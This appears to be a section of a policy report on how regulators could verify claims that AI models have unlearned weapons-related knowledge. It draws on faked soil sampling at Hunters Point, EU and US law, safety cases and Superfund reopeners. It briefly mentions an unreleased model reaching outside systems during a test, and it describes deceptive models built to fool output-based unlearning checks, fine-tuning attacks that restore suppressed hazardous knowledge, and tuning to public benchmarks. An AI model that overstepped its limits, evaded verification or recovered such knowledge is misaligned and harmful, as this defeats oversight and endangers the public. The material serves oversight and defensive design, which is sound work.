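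## Who carries out the tests

A regulator can apply limits to a model's scores only if the people who measured the scores were competent and honest. The owner of contaminated land usually hires a contractor to measure the contamination. At a former naval base in San Francisco, some of the contractor's staff faked results, and the records show in detail which safeguards detected the fraud.

### Clean dirt at Hunters Point

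Hunters Point Naval Shipyard became a Superfund site in 1989, partly because of Cold War radiological experiments. The Navy planned to hand it over to the city in parcels for development (Mission Local, 2026). The Navy hired the engineering company Tetra Tech EC to remove radioactive soil and show that the remaining soil met the limits.

One supervisor described the routine in a plea agreement published by the Justice Department. Tetra Tech's engineers marked the sampling points, and the supervisor's technicians dug up soil at each one, bagged it, labelled it and sent it to a laboratory. If a sample failed, the company had to do more clean-up and sample again until everything passed.

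Two supervisors, Stephen Rolfe and Justin Hubbard, avoided this by sending in soil from elsewhere. In 2012 Hubbard drove to another part of the base, filled a bucket with clean dirt, and labeled the sample bags with bar codes that gave a false location. He admitted switching the samples for four survey units in one day. Rolfe estimated that he had told his team to get clean dirt about twenty times. Both pleaded guilty to falsifying records, and a judge sentenced each to eight months in prison, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office in *Radiation Control Technician Supervisors Sentenced For Falsifying Former Hunter’s Point Naval Shipyard* (2018).

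Workers told the San Francisco Bay View that Tetra Tech's practices began to change in 2011, when its contract switched from payment for time and materials to a fixed price (*2020 hindsight on dirty deeds done dirt cheap at Hunters Point*, 2020). Under a fixed price, every failed sample would have cost the company money.

The Navy found discrepancies in the soil data during a quality review in 2012. Tetra Tech and NRC, which licensed the company, each investigated. In July 2016, NRC (2016) announced that two workers had deliberately falsified samples in one parcel, and proposed a $7,000 fine. NRC explained that it withdrew the fine that October, when Tetra Tech agreed to measures including staff training and three years of third-party quality reviews.

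The unreliable data went far beyond one parcel. The U.S. Navy reviewed more than 900,000 results and concluded that it could not rely on the data Tetra Tech had collected. For two parcels, EPA (2017) and two state agencies then checked the Navy's review and found many more suspect survey units:

| | Navy recommended resampling | Regulators considered suspect |
|---|---|---|
| Parcel B | 15% | 90% |
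| Parcel G | 49% | 97% |

The U.S. Navy counted only signs of falsification, while the regulators also counted poor work, such as missing scans. The 97 per cent figure for Parcel G does not mean that workers faked that share of the data, or that that much of the soil was contaminated. The Navy later said both sides agreed that all of Tetra Tech's radiological work areas needed retesting.

The regulators found many of the signs by comparing measurements that should have agreed. Technicians had to take extra samples where the scanner read highest, but in a few trenches these samples measured lower than those from random points. Elsewhere, readings supposedly from different places varied so little that they probably came from the same place. Some samples' weights differed significantly between the on-site and off-site laboratories, and in some trenches the two laboratories' results differed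 more than tenfold. The Navy and the regulators had already approved earlier reports based on these data.

### Settlements and retesting

In August 2026 a federal judge approved a $57 million settlement between Tetra Tech and the government, nearly 13 years after the first whistleblower suit. The whistleblowers' share is 21 per cent, or almost $12 million, according to Daily Journal's *Judge approves $57M Tetra Tech False Claims Act settlement* (2026). The judge had refused to approve a $57 million deal in November 2025 (Law360, *United States of America et al v. Tetra Tech EC, Inc*). Tetra Tech had also agreed in 2025 to pay $40 million under the Superfund law. More than 300 homeowners on the one finished residential parcel got nothing for their economic losses, because the same judge ruled that the company was not liable for those losses (Maxwell, 2026, *Judge Says Federal Law Protects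 Navy Contractor In Botched Hunters Point Shipyard*).

For the retesting, the Navy hired separate contractors to watch the sampling and independent experts to review the plans and results. Off-site laboratories analyse the soil, and regulators can take their own samples. Greenaction (2024), a campaign group, says the plans called for resampling a third of Tetra Tech's work, and all of it if any contamination was found. The group alleges that this has happened several times and that the Navy has not kept to the agreement. Its *Second Amended Complaint* (2025) says retesting found strontium-90 in Parcel G. Mission Local reports that the Navy found more radioactive material as recently as spring 2026, and that the clean-up may take another decade.

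The newer checks also identified a false alarm. An air filter from November 2024 appeared to contain plutonium above the site's action level, but a scan before shipping had found nothing unusual, the laboratory's field blanks were also contaminated, and a second analysis found no plutonium. EPA (2026) concluded that the laboratory had very likely made an error. The Navy received the result in March 2025 but didn't share it with regulators until October. A rule requiring laboratories to send results to the owner and the regulator on the same day would have prevented that delay.

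### Where each safeguard applies

A laboratory can measure a soil sample accurately and still be wrong about the site, because it can't tell where the soil came from. Chain of custody, a signed record of who held a sample and when, from collection onward, is meant to prevent this. At Hunters Point the people who swapped the soil could also falsify the paperwork. Crews seldom recorded GPS coordinates, so nobody could later confirm where they had dug. The Navy suggested re-analysing stored samples, but EPA rejected this, partly because custody forms were missing or false.

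Split samples would not have exposed the swap either. A technician mixes one sample, divides it and sends the halves to two laboratories. Comparing their results reveals mistakes or dishonesty at one of them, but if the bag contains clean dirt from elsewhere on the base, both laboratories will correctly find it clean. Having an outsider choose the sampling points also fails if the contractor's crew digs unobserved.

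In a confirmatory survey, the regulator or someone it hires takes new measurements of part of the site. The California Department of Public Health did this on Parcel A-1, where people already lived. NBC Bay Area reports that the department found one buried Navy deck marker containing radium, which state officials did not consider a hazard. Every other anomaly was natural potassium. Such a survey doesn't depend on the contractor's honesty. It can miss faked data where the ground is clean, but missing them there is least dangerous.

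Each safeguard has a fairly close counterpart for models:

| What can go wrong | Safeguard at a site | Counterpart for a model |
|---|---|---|
| The owner samples only where results will be good | A third party chooses the points | The regulator writes hidden questions |
| Someone swaps the sample | Chain of custody | Proof that the tested weights are the released weights |
| A laboratory makes errors or cheats | Split samples | Two teams test the same weights separately |
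| The whole survey is unreliable | Confirmatory survey | The regulator runs its own relearning tests |

#### Hidden questions

A developer who knows the test questions can tune the unlearning to them, even unintentionally. WMDP has been public since 2024, so a good score on it may partly reflect such tuning. A regulator could tell developers which topics it will test but keep the questions secret, then compare the model's score on the secret questions with its score on the public ones.

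The hidden set has to be large. Li and colleagues withheld 122 questions. A model with a true accuracy of 30 per cent will often score four points too high or too low by chance on a set that size, so only a gap of about eight or nine points between its hidden-set score and its WMDP biology score would be convincing evidence of tuning.

A hidden question also stops being hidden once a tester sends it to a model on the developer's servers, because the developer can record it. Testers would have to run the model on their own machines or replace the questions after each use.

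Testers can also look for patterns like those at Hunters Point. On 1,273 four-choice questions, a model that guesses will seldom score below about 22.5 per cent. A much lower score suggests that the model recognises the right answers and avoids them. A damaged model that keeps choosing the same letter can also score somewhat low, so testers should check for that first.

#### The regulator's own relearning runs

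A developer can design a defence around the attacks it expects. The regulator should therefore choose the training data and settings for its tests independently, and keep them secret until the developer has submitted the model.

The computing needed to test smaller models is affordable. Maiwald and colleagues estimated the cost of reversing the filtering in *Deep Ignorance* at under $100 for a model with 6.9 billion parameters. If the cost grows in proportion to size, one run on a model a hundred times larger would cost up to $10,000, and trying 50 combinations of data and settings would cost up to $500,000. That is a lot for a university group, but probably not for a company that trains such models. To save money, a regulator could copy the resampling rule that Greenaction describes and run a third of the planned tests, then all of them if any knowledge returns.

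#### The same weights

A developer could submit a thoroughly unlearned model for testing and release a different one. With an open-weight model, this is easy to detect. The tester publishes a cryptographic hash of the tested weights, which is a short code that changes if any weight changes. Anyone who downloads the released model can compute its hash and compare the two.

A hosted model is harder to check because outsiders never receive its weights. The company could change them the day after the test. *zkUnlearner* partly addresses this problem by having the developer publish a commitment to the updated model, a cryptographic record that the developer can't alter later without detection. Users would still need proof that the answers they receive come from the committed model. Zero-knowledge proofs can provide this in principle, but for a large model they take far more computing than producing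 the answer. Inspectors could instead keep a copy of the tested model, send the same prompts to it and to the public service, and investigate differences too large to come from rounding or random sampling.

### What a tester can learn from each kind of access

A tester who can only prompt the model can find out what it reveals to a user who asks in various ways. One good hazardous answer disproves a claim that the knowledge is gone, but even a thousand failed attempts can't prove the claim, because the model may be refusing, a filter may be blocking its output, or the knowledge may be suppressed rather than removed. *Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition* describes testing with prompts alone as the weakest level of assurance and treats access to the model's internals as a prerequisite for a trustworthy audit. Prompting does match the threat for a hosted model that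 no customer can fine-tune, though the tester has to trust the company about which model is answering.

Fine-tuning access lets the tester run a relearning test without holding the weights. The tester uploads training data, the company's servers train a copy of the model, and the tester questions it. This can distinguish suppression from deeper removal, but the company controls the experiment. It may reject hazardous training data, limit the number of steps or fix the learning rate, and any of these could make a weak removal look strong. The tester also can't compress the weights or examine activations. If the model recovers the knowledge despite these restrictions, a regulator could accept that the removal failed the test, but should be wary of a pass.

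A tester with the full weights can run all of these tests on their own hardware, with no one filtering the results. But calculating a recovery rate also requires the original model. *Deletion You Can Check* (Gulati and Wunder, 2026) therefore distinguishes three groups of auditors: those who can see only the released model's outputs, those who also have the model from before unlearning, and those who can also inspect parameters and gradients.

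The original model still has the hazardous knowledge, so every extra copy is another chance for someone to steal it. Inspectors could work on an isolated machine at the company's premises, provided they install their own software and compute the hashes themselves.

### When the developer cheats

So far researchers have studied cheating mostly in privacy cases, where a company claims to have deleted someone's data. According to *Towards Reliable Forgetting* (2025), a dishonest company might control the training data, the updates, the logs, and any final fine-tuning done to pass the checks. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Verification of Machine Unlearning is Fragile*, sorted existing verification strategies into two types and found a way for a company to get past both while keeping the information it claimed to have removed.

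A November 2026 reply, *Rethinking the Verification of Machine Unlearning* (Zhou, Zhu and Liu, 2026), showed how serious the problem is for tests of a model's answers, which the company handles before the verifier sees them. Zhou, Zhu and Liu built deceptive models that kept their internal representations of the supposedly forgotten data, and these models fooled output-based checks about 97 per cent of the time.

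Zhou and colleagues' own check looks inside the model instead:

1. Run the original and the submitted model on the data the company claims to have removed, and on an equally large set of similar data it was allowed to keep.
2. For each item, measure four kinds of internal change: which units are active, how far the representation has moved, whether its nearest neighbours are still the same, and how closely it still resembles other examples of its class.
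3. Subtract the average change for the kept data from the average for the removed data. This cancels changes that affected the whole model.
4. Shuffle the labels "removed" and "kept" many times to see how large a difference arises by chance, and express each real difference *G* as

$$Z = \frac{G-\mu_0}{\sigma_0}$$

where μ₀ and σ₀ are the mean and standard deviation of the shuffled differences. The check accepts the claim only if the second-largest of the four *Z* values exceeds what shuffling would normally produce, so one odd measurement isn't enough.

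This method rejected more than 99 per cent of the deceptive submissions, and its overall accuracy in verifying unlearning was about 95 to 99 per cent. The main experiments used image classifiers. Zhou and colleagues assume that the verifier is running the submitted model, and their method does not cover proving that this is also the deployed model.

The check detects whether something changed inside the model, but hazardous knowledge can remain after such a change. RMU is designed to push activations on hazardous text far from their original values, so an RMU model would probably pass, yet fine-tuning restores most of its hazardous knowledge. Zhou and colleagues' method could expose a developer who did nothing and faked the answers, but the regulator would still need a relearning test to catch one who used a weak method in good faith.

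*Auditable Unlearning for LLMs* (2026) points out that even retraining from scratch can't demonstrate unlearning to an outsider, who sees only another set of weights. It argues that developers should design unlearning systems to produce evidence as they run. Hunters Point supports this argument, because the stored soil could no longer serve as evidence once the custody records had failed.

### Secret material and scarce skill

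Outside testers need dangerous material to run their tests. Realistic hidden questions and their answers would be useful to an attacker, and a good set of relearning data would be more useful still, because assembling it may be the hardest part of undoing a removal. A successful relearning run also leaves the tester with a working hazardous model. Testers would therefore need their own custody rules, including a record of every copy and its destruction.

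Secrecy makes the testers harder to check. PEER, a campaign group, used a freedom of information request to obtain a second EPA review of Tetra Tech's data, and reports that regulators had found problems in nearly all the survey units in that review too (PEER, 2018). Outsiders could not get the data from a secret biology test this way. A regulator could publish the number of questions, the scoring rules and the results, along with a hash of the question file so that any later change to it could be detected. A second team with clearance could then repeat the test, as a second laboratory does with a split sample.

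Such teams need people who understand weapons-related biology, fine-tuning and statistics. Gulati and Wunder show how easily a careful tester can go wrong. They studied records that a company adds by fine-tuning and later deletes, using a common score that should be close to 0.5 if a model can't be told apart from one that never saw the records. When they retrained a model without the records, which guaranteed a genuine deletion, the score in one case was 0.257, so the test would have failed an honest developer. The comparison records seem to have caused this, since replacing them with unused records from the same source moved the score to 0.523. Where the test did work on a retrained model, none of the three approximate unlearning methods they tried met all their criteria for forgetting and for preserving the rest of the model.

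Few organisations have this mix of skills. The UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of NIST, test advanced models for their governments. Two private groups also do related work: SecureBio writes and runs biology tests, and METR evaluates how well models carry out long tasks on their own. These organisations mostly measure what a model can do. To check a removal claim, they would also have to attack the model and build controls.

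With so few testers, developers may end up choosing and paying the people who judge them. Hiring a separate company is not enough to prevent this problem, because Tetra Tech was separate from the Navy and results at Hunters Point were still faked. A regulator could charge the developer a fee, assign the tester itself, and pay the tester the same amount whether the model passes or fails. It could also protect and reward employees who report faked results, since workers' reports helped reveal the extent of the faking at Hunters Point.

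## What AI rules now ask of a removal claim

As of early December 2026, no AI rule in force in the European Union or the United States appears to specify how a developer must prove that a model has unlearned hazardous knowledge. Developers who make this claim must still follow more general safety rules, which vary widely in how much proof they require. The most detailed test for a similar claim comes from European privacy law, which developers can avoid by showing that a model contains no personal data.

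### Europe's safety code

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on developers of the most capable general-purpose models. They can meet these duties by following the safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), drafted by working groups under Matthias Samwald, Yoshua Bengio and Marietje Schaake. Signing the code is optional, and artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) notes that developers may show compliance in other ways. According to the overview, the European Commission can request information, get access to a model or order a recall from 2 August 2026.

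The Code lists filtering of training data as an example of a safety measure, though its illustration is data that might teach a model to misreport its own reasoning. It does not mention unlearning, which would presumably count as a change to the model's behaviour or as an "emerging" measure. Every measure must be "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure", which the Code says includes fine-tuning attacks and jailbreaks. The robustness required depends partly on how the developer releases the model. A company that unlearned an open-weight model and reported only a low WMDP score would therefore struggle to show that it had followed the Code.

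The appendix on testing is more specific. Developers have to bring out a model's abilities at least as well as the relevant attackers could, and fine-tuning is one of the suggested techniques. Evaluators should get at least 20 working days for most tests, the version of the model with the fewest safety measures and, where appropriate, access to activations and gradients. If unlearning counts as a safety measure, that version would be the model before unlearning, which evaluators need to calculate a recovery rate. But a developer who described unlearning as the last stage of training could hand over the unlearned model with its refusals switched off, and evaluators would have nothing to compare it with.

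The Code leaves developers to set their own limits. Each company defines risk tiers in terms of measurable capabilities, then adds a safety margin for weak testing and for measures that attackers might get round. The Code does give figures for one attacker in its section on the theft of model weights, a group comparable to ten experienced security professionals with several months and up to €1 million. Developers have no such figures for fine-tuning attacks. Maiwald and colleagues put the cost of undoing the filtering in *Deep Ignorance* at no more than $100, so if developers assumed the same €1 million budget, the attacker could afford roughly 10,000 runs.

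Regulators should closely watch the exemption that lets a developer skip outside evaluation if its model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model that has already passed a full assessment or reached the market before the Code. That reference model may have learned a great deal of hazardous material, so it can't substitute for one never trained on such material. To qualify, the new model must score no higher than the reference on quick benchmarks, and unlearning is very effective at lowering such scores. The developer must also be unaware of any difference between the models, including in their safety measures, that could foreseeably raise the risk. A regulator could reasonably require a relearning test before accepting that an unlearned model meets this second condition. Otherwise, a developer could use a misleading score to avoid the outside tests most likely to reveal remaining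 hazardous knowledge.

### California and New York

California's SB 53 became law in September 2025. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in a database of AI laws, it covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and places the most duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish a framework describing how they set thresholds for dangerous capabilities, reduce the risks and use outside assessors. With each new model, they must also publish summaries of their risk assessments and the results. The law doesn't mention unlearning or data filtering, and it doesn't limit what knowledge a model may contain.

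The law's size threshold excludes the models on which researchers have tested removal. Training one of the *Deep Ignorance* models took about 2.3 × 10²² operations, less than 1/4,000 of the threshold.

SB 53 could still punish a false removal claim. It forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from a model or about how the developer manages that risk, unless the statement was made in good faith and was reasonable in the circumstances. A company would find it hard to defend announcing that its model can no longer help with biological weapons if its own relearning test had restored the knowledge. A company that had run only WMDP could argue that it believed the score, so the exception gives developers some reason not to run a relearning test. That defence should weaken over time, because researchers have been publishing successful relearning attacks since 2024.

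The law also excludes risks from information that is publicly accessible in substantially similar form from a source "other than a foundation model". A developer would have little legal reason, then, to remove facts that anyone can find in published papers. But a rival's open-weight model is a foundation model, so a developer can't use it to justify leaving the same knowledge in place. This sensibly addresses the problem, raised earlier, of companies citing one another's models. The exclusion also covers only information, and a model that finds the mistake in a user's failed experiment is giving help that probably isn't published anywhere.

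New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) groups it with the California law and one in Illinois, and describes all three as concerned with transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. Laws of this kind mainly let a regulator hold a developer to what it has published, so a developer that promises little about removal doesn't have to prove much.

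### Proposals in Washington

Federal guidance on misuse is voluntary. NIST's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, whose second draft appeared in January 2025, advises developers to measure and control the risk of misuse before they release a model.

Three bills in Congress would go further, though none was law in early December 2026. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, explain that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws. The differences between them matter for removal claims:

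- The FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards in its revised form. The original bill of July 2026 included independent audits and risk-management frameworks, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The November revision turned it into a minimum on which states could build, as Hashim, Irwin and Ford reported in *Policy can still work on short timelines* (2026).
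- The MONITOR Act would require government approval before a developer releases an advanced model. If the developer's case for approval depended on unlearning, officials would have to decide whether to believe it.
- The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. They might then be able to test the original and the unlearned weights side by side, without either leaving the building.

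The White House is moving faster than Congress on auditors. Hashim and colleagues report that its SI Force has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. After that deadline, auditors will still have to choose how to test a removal claim.

### When a model contains no personal data

The European Data Protection Board brings together the EU's national privacy authorities. In September 2024 the Irish authority asked it whether a model trained on personal data always counts as anonymous. The Board answered no in its *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024). Personal data can remain "absorbed" in a model's parameters even if the developer never intended the model to reveal it, so authorities have to judge each model separately.

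Developers have a strong interest in showing that their models are anonymous, much as a landowner has in getting a contaminated site released from regulatory control. If a company collected personal data unlawfully but can show that the finished model is anonymous, EU data protection law doesn't apply to the model's later operation, as long as that operation involves no personal data.

The test allows only an insignificant chance of extracting personal data about people in the training set directly from the model, and only an insignificant chance of obtaining such data through queries, whether on purpose or by accident. Both limits apply to every person in the training data, so a model that had memorised one person's telephone number would fail even if it revealed nothing about anyone else.

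Authorities have to consider "all the means reasonably likely to be used" by the developer or by anyone else. The EDPB lists factors that help to settle what those means are:

- the training data, the model and the training procedure;
- the setting in which the developer releases or uses the model;
- any additional information an attacker might have;
- the cost and time needed to get that information;
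- the technology available now, and how it is developing.

Authorities may accept different levels of testing for public and internal models, because unknown people can try unknown methods on a public model, while an internal one may be open only to employees.

#### The evidence a developer should supply

The EDPB suggests four kinds of evidence. The first covers design, meaning which sources the developer left out, what it filtered before training, and whether it used a technique such as differential privacy, which mathematically limits how much any one record can affect the model. Design also includes output filters, but the Board notes that these may do nothing against someone with direct access to the model. The second is audits and code reviews to confirm that engineers built what the design described. The third is attack tests, which authorities assess for scope, frequency, quantity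 and quality. The fourth is documentation of who ran each test, when and how they ran it, what they found, and which attackers the developer had in mind when it chose its protections.

This list includes filtering before training but not unlearning, although a later passage on protecting individuals mentions techniques that try to remove or suppress personal data after training. No item on the list is conclusive by itself. The Board is especially careful about tests, because a model that withstands well-known attacks has shown resistance only to those attacks. If an authority can't confirm from the documents that the developer's measures worked, it may find that the developer has failed its duty to demonstrate compliance. This puts the burden of proof on the developer, as MARSSIM's Scenario A does, but without specifying error rates or a sample size.

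Later guidance and a court ruling add some detail. The Board issued draft guidelines on replacing names with codes in January 2025. In July 2025 the French authority, CNIL, published advice on deciding whether a model falls under data protection law, including by testing it with re-identification attacks. In September 2025 the EU's Court of Justice held, in a dispute between two EU bodies, that whether coded data is personal can depend on the holder's means of identifying people. This is consistent with judging a model partly by who can obtain it.

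#### Applying the test to hazardous knowledge

Much of this would carry over to weapons-related knowledge. An open-weight model treated with RMU would fail the first part, because the ten-example fine-tuning attack by Łucki and colleagues is well within reasonable means. The same model might pass if a company kept it on its own servers and did not let customers fine-tune it, provided that prompts alone could not recover the knowledge and the weights were unlikely enough to be stolen. A regulator could reach both results without deciding whether the knowledge was still in the model.

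The factor about additional information also helps in assessing attacks that may teach the model hazardous knowledge rather than recover what unlearning left behind. A privacy authority already has to ask what information the attacker supplied and how hard it was to get, and a safety regulator could ask the same about fine-tuning data.

The word "insignificant" causes more difficulty. The EDPB refers to the Court of Justice's 2016 *Breyer* judgment, which treated the risk of identification as insignificant if the law prohibited it or if it would take disproportionate time, cost and labour. A legal ban may deter a company from identifying its customers, but it would do little to stop someone already willing to commit mass murder. A safety regulator would therefore have to drop the legal test, keep the one about effort, and add a numerical threshold. Privacy authorities can manage without a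 threshold because they judge one case at a time and can order changes later, but no regulator can recall an open-weight model after its release.

The Board's test is also limited to personal data from the model's training, such as a person's employer memorised from a web page. A model that works out a hazardous answer for itself would pass a similarly worded test, because it has revealed nothing from the forget set. A version for hazardous knowledge would therefore have to cover dangerous help from any source.

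### Ordering a company to delete the model

A regulator that doubts partial removal can require a company to delete the whole model, as the US Federal Trade Commission has done in several privacy cases. Everalbum had promised users of its photo app that it would delete their pictures if they closed their accounts but, according to the Commission, kept them. Under a 2021 settlement, the company had to delete those pictures and the facial recognition models and algorithms it had developed with users' photos. In 2022 the Commission made WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, destroy algorithms built on data that its app had unlawfully collected from children. The pharmacy chain Rite Aid agreed in 2023 to delete facial recognition images and the models derived from them.

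Everalbum is the most relevant of these cases, since the complaint was partly about a false deletion claim. The remedy did not require anyone to measure how much a particular set of photographs still influenced a face recognition model.

Deleting a more valuable model causes a greater loss. Everalbum lost the recognition feature of a photo app, whereas a frontier model may have cost a great deal to train and have millions of users who have done nothing wrong. A regulator would hesitate to order its destruction over a few thousand virology papers, and a developer who knew this would not take the threat very seriously. The orders also rested on unlawful or deceptive handling of data, while collecting published virology papers is generally legal. Deletion works only while the company controls every copy, so it would not work for open-weight models.

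The threat might still be useful before release. A regulator could require a developer to choose between proving removal to a fixed standard and retraining without the material, much as a landowner chooses between more sampling and more digging.

### Making a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Engineers have long written them for nuclear plants and railways. They break the main claim into smaller ones and attach evidence to each, so that a reviewer can see where the argument is weak.

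*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) classifies the arguments AI developers might use. In an inability argument, the developer claims that the model could not cause the harm even if someone tried to make it do so. In a control argument, the developer claims that measures around the model would prevent the harm. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) sets out an inability argument for cyberattacks. Someone using the template starts from ways an attack could cause harm, chooses tasks to represent them, and reports how the model did on those tasks.

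Unlearning fits an inability argument only if the knowledge is gone, not if it is merely hard to reach. An inability case for an unlearned model would need at least these claims:

| Claim | Evidence for it | What would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| The tests cover the help an attacker would need | Specialists' account of how an attack could happen | An important step that no test covers |
| The model can't give that help as released | Written answers and practical tasks, with refusals and filters off | One reliable way to get the help |
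| Fine-tuning doesn't bring it back | Relearning runs, with a spiked copy to show that the attack works | Recovery by any method the attacker could afford |
| The model can't work it out or use it from a document | Open-book tests and tasks with search tools | Dangerous results even though nothing was left over |
| The tested model is the released one | A hash of the weights | Any later change to them |

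All five claims have to hold. If a reviewer is 95 per cent confident in each, and the claims are independent, they should be only about 77 per cent confident in the whole case. Developers often have their best evidence for the second claim, but raising confidence in it from 95 to 99 per cent brings confidence in the whole case to only about 81 per cent. Evidence about fine-tuning would usually help more, because confidence in that claim starts much lower.

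A developer who filtered the data before training has a somewhat easier argument to make. They don't have to account for an original model that had the knowledge, and they can support the third claim with records as well as tests. They still have to support the fourth claim, where filtering gave the least protection.

#### What developers have written so far

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* bars deployment of a model with "High" capability until the company has "sufficiently minimized" the associated risks. An internal group recommends safeguards, which OpenAI's leaders can accept or reject. OpenAI (2026) added a Frontier Governance Framework in May to explain how its practices align with SB 53 and the EU code. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that by August the company was rewriting its safety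 rules after an unreleased model reached outside systems during a test.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, introduced safety cases. The company now requires a review before a model moves from research to use by staff, and another before release. A removal claim would fit naturally in a safety case. Reviewers could send it back if the relearning evidence was missing, though they work for the company that wants to release the model.

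For companies without a safety framework, METR (2025) provides a template for one under the EU code, with sample wording, blanks to fill in, and a part on whether safety measures work. The template covers a company's general policy, so the developer would still have to write the argument about a particular model.

### Has any release depended on unlearning?

No developer appears to have publicly based a release decision on unlearning, but some have filtered training data. In August 2025, Anthropic described experiments in which it removed weapons-related text before training, and OpenAI released its open-weight gpt-oss models after filtering hazardous biology from their training data.

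OpenAI's decision to release gpt-oss is the closest public example, and it did not depend on a claim that the filter had worked. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned gpt-oss to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity, and let the biology version browse the web. The fine-tuned model did worse than OpenAI's o3, a hosted model the company had rated below its "High" threshold. It added at most a little to the biology capabilities already available from other open-weight models. Wallace and colleagues report that these results contributed to the decision to release gpt-oss.

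This is an inability argument about the model after an attack, so it does not matter whether the missing knowledge was removed, never learned or only hidden. As with any test by the developer's own staff, the testers may not find the best attack. The argument also works only for a model that stays below the threshold when someone tries hard to raise its capabilities. A developer whose model would cross the threshold after fine-tuning needs the removal itself to hold, and this has not yet been tested in a public release decision.

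## Reopening the decision after release

A regulator that accepts a removal claim may later learn that the claim was wrong. Superfund settlements address a similar problem. A company that pays to clean a site wants to know when its obligations end, while the government wants to be able to return if the site proves dangerous. Section 122(f) of the Superfund law, set out in the U.S. Code's *Settlements*, partly satisfies both.

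### What a settling company gets

The company signs a consent decree, a settlement that a court approves and enforces. In exchange, the government may give it a covenant not to sue, a promise not to sue it again over the same contamination. The promise covers future liability, meaning any work beyond the agreed clean-up, only once EPA certifies that the clean-up is complete.

With few exceptions, the covenant must include a reopener, a clause that lets the government sue over conditions that were unknown at certification. *Reopener Liability under Section 122 of CERCLA* (Addison, 1991) cites a federal court that rejected a proposed settlement in 1989 because it lacked this clause.

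Permanent remedies are one exception. If treatment destroys the waste or permanently immobilises it, the government has to promise not to sue over that waste later. EPA's *Superfund Program; Covenants Not To Sue* (1987) gives the example of a site with contamination 30 feet deep, where only the top five feet need incinerating. The company can get the full promise for the incinerated soil, but the usual reopeners apply to the 25 feet below it. Storing waste in a container does not qualify, however durable the container is. RMU would not qualify by that standard either, because fine-tuning brings back most of what RMU suppresses.

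EPA used its general authority under the statute to add a reopener for new information showing that a remedy no longer protects people or the environment. It argued that scientists were still too uncertain about the effects of hazardous substances, how to detect them and how well remedies work. It also took the law's periodic review requirement as a sign that Congress wanted companies to stay responsible for remedies that fail.

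EPA will not reopen a case under this clause just because a better clean-up technology has appeared or someone has reanalysed the data the agency used to choose the remedy. A health study showing that the old limit was unsafe could be enough. An earlier policy required EPA to show an "imminent and substantial endangerment" before reopening a settlement. Congress left that threshold out of the unknown-conditions reopener, and EPA then dropped it from the new-information reopener too, partly to avoid long disputes over which reopener applied.

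### Before and after certification

A model consent decree in the Federal Register (1995) lets EPA demand more work, both before and after certification, if previously unknown conditions or information indicate that the clean-up does not protect people or the environment. Separate clauses cover the two periods, and they differ in what counts as previously known. Before certification, this is only what was in the record when EPA chose the remedy. After certification, it also includes everything EPA received under the decree before certification.

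Suppose EPA chooses a remedy in 2010, the company reports a forgotten waste tank in 2013, and EPA certifies the clean-up in 2016. Before certification, the tank counts as a previously unknown condition, so EPA could use it to demand more work. After certification, it counts as a known condition, and EPA can't reopen the case because of the tank alone. A company therefore has a good reason to report problems before certification.

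EPA and the Justice Department issued the current model decree (EPA, 2021). Feltman-Frank explains that the decree combines the reopeners into one clause that applies at any time, but keeps the two dates for deciding what EPA already knew.

### Does anyone get finality?

Addison, a lawyer in Dallas, called the new-information reopener "an invitation to perpetual liability". Suppose a company cleans soil to four parts per million of benzene, as its settlement requires, and regulators later lower the safe level. EPA could then demand more work. The company would also struggle to prove that EPA had known about a problem that was missing from the official record. Addison expected EPA to reopen a significant percentage of sites.

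By 1995 the government had accepted part of this complaint. It kept both reopeners but narrowed a separate clause, the one companies had objected to most strongly. That clause, which they called a "blank check", obliged them to do any further work EPA thought necessary to meet the clean-up standards. The revised decree lets EPA order changes only if they fit the remedy already chosen. For anything more, the government has to bring a new case, in which the company can defend itself. Officials may give up the right to bring such a case if the company pays a premium.

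The best reason for keeping them is that someone has to pay for a failure nobody foresaw, and the company helped create the hazard and negotiated the settlement, while the neighbours did neither. But Addison is right that a company can't budget for an unlimited liability, and one that expects endless demands may fight in court instead of cleaning the site.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's release decisions are much more final. Under 10 CFR 20.1401(c), once the Commission has ended a site's licence, it requires more clean-up only if new information leads it to conclude that the site did not meet the release criteria and that the remaining radioactivity could pose a significant threat to public health and safety. Tightening the criteria later would not be enough. EPA, by contrast, can return to a site that met every requirement if new science shows that the requirements were too weak.

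### Five-year reviews

According to EPA OIG (2025), the agency's inspector general, the law requires a review at least every five years wherever a clean-up leaves hazardous substances at a site. The findings for three recent fiscal years were:

| Finding | EPA, 2022 | EPA, 2023 | EPA, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protective | 84 | 64 | 54 |
| Protective in the short term | 128 | 143 | 140 |
| Will be protective | 26 | 15 | 15 |
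| Judgement deferred | 20 | 30 | 42 |
| Not protective | 5 | 4 | 10 |
| Total | 263 | 256 | 261 |

Reviewers judged the remedy not protective in 19 of 780 reviews, or 2.4 per cent. In another 92, or 12 per cent, they did not have enough information to decide. More than half found only short-term protection, meaning people are safe for now but more work is needed to keep them safe. The share that found the remedy protective without qualification fell from 32 to 21 per cent in two years.

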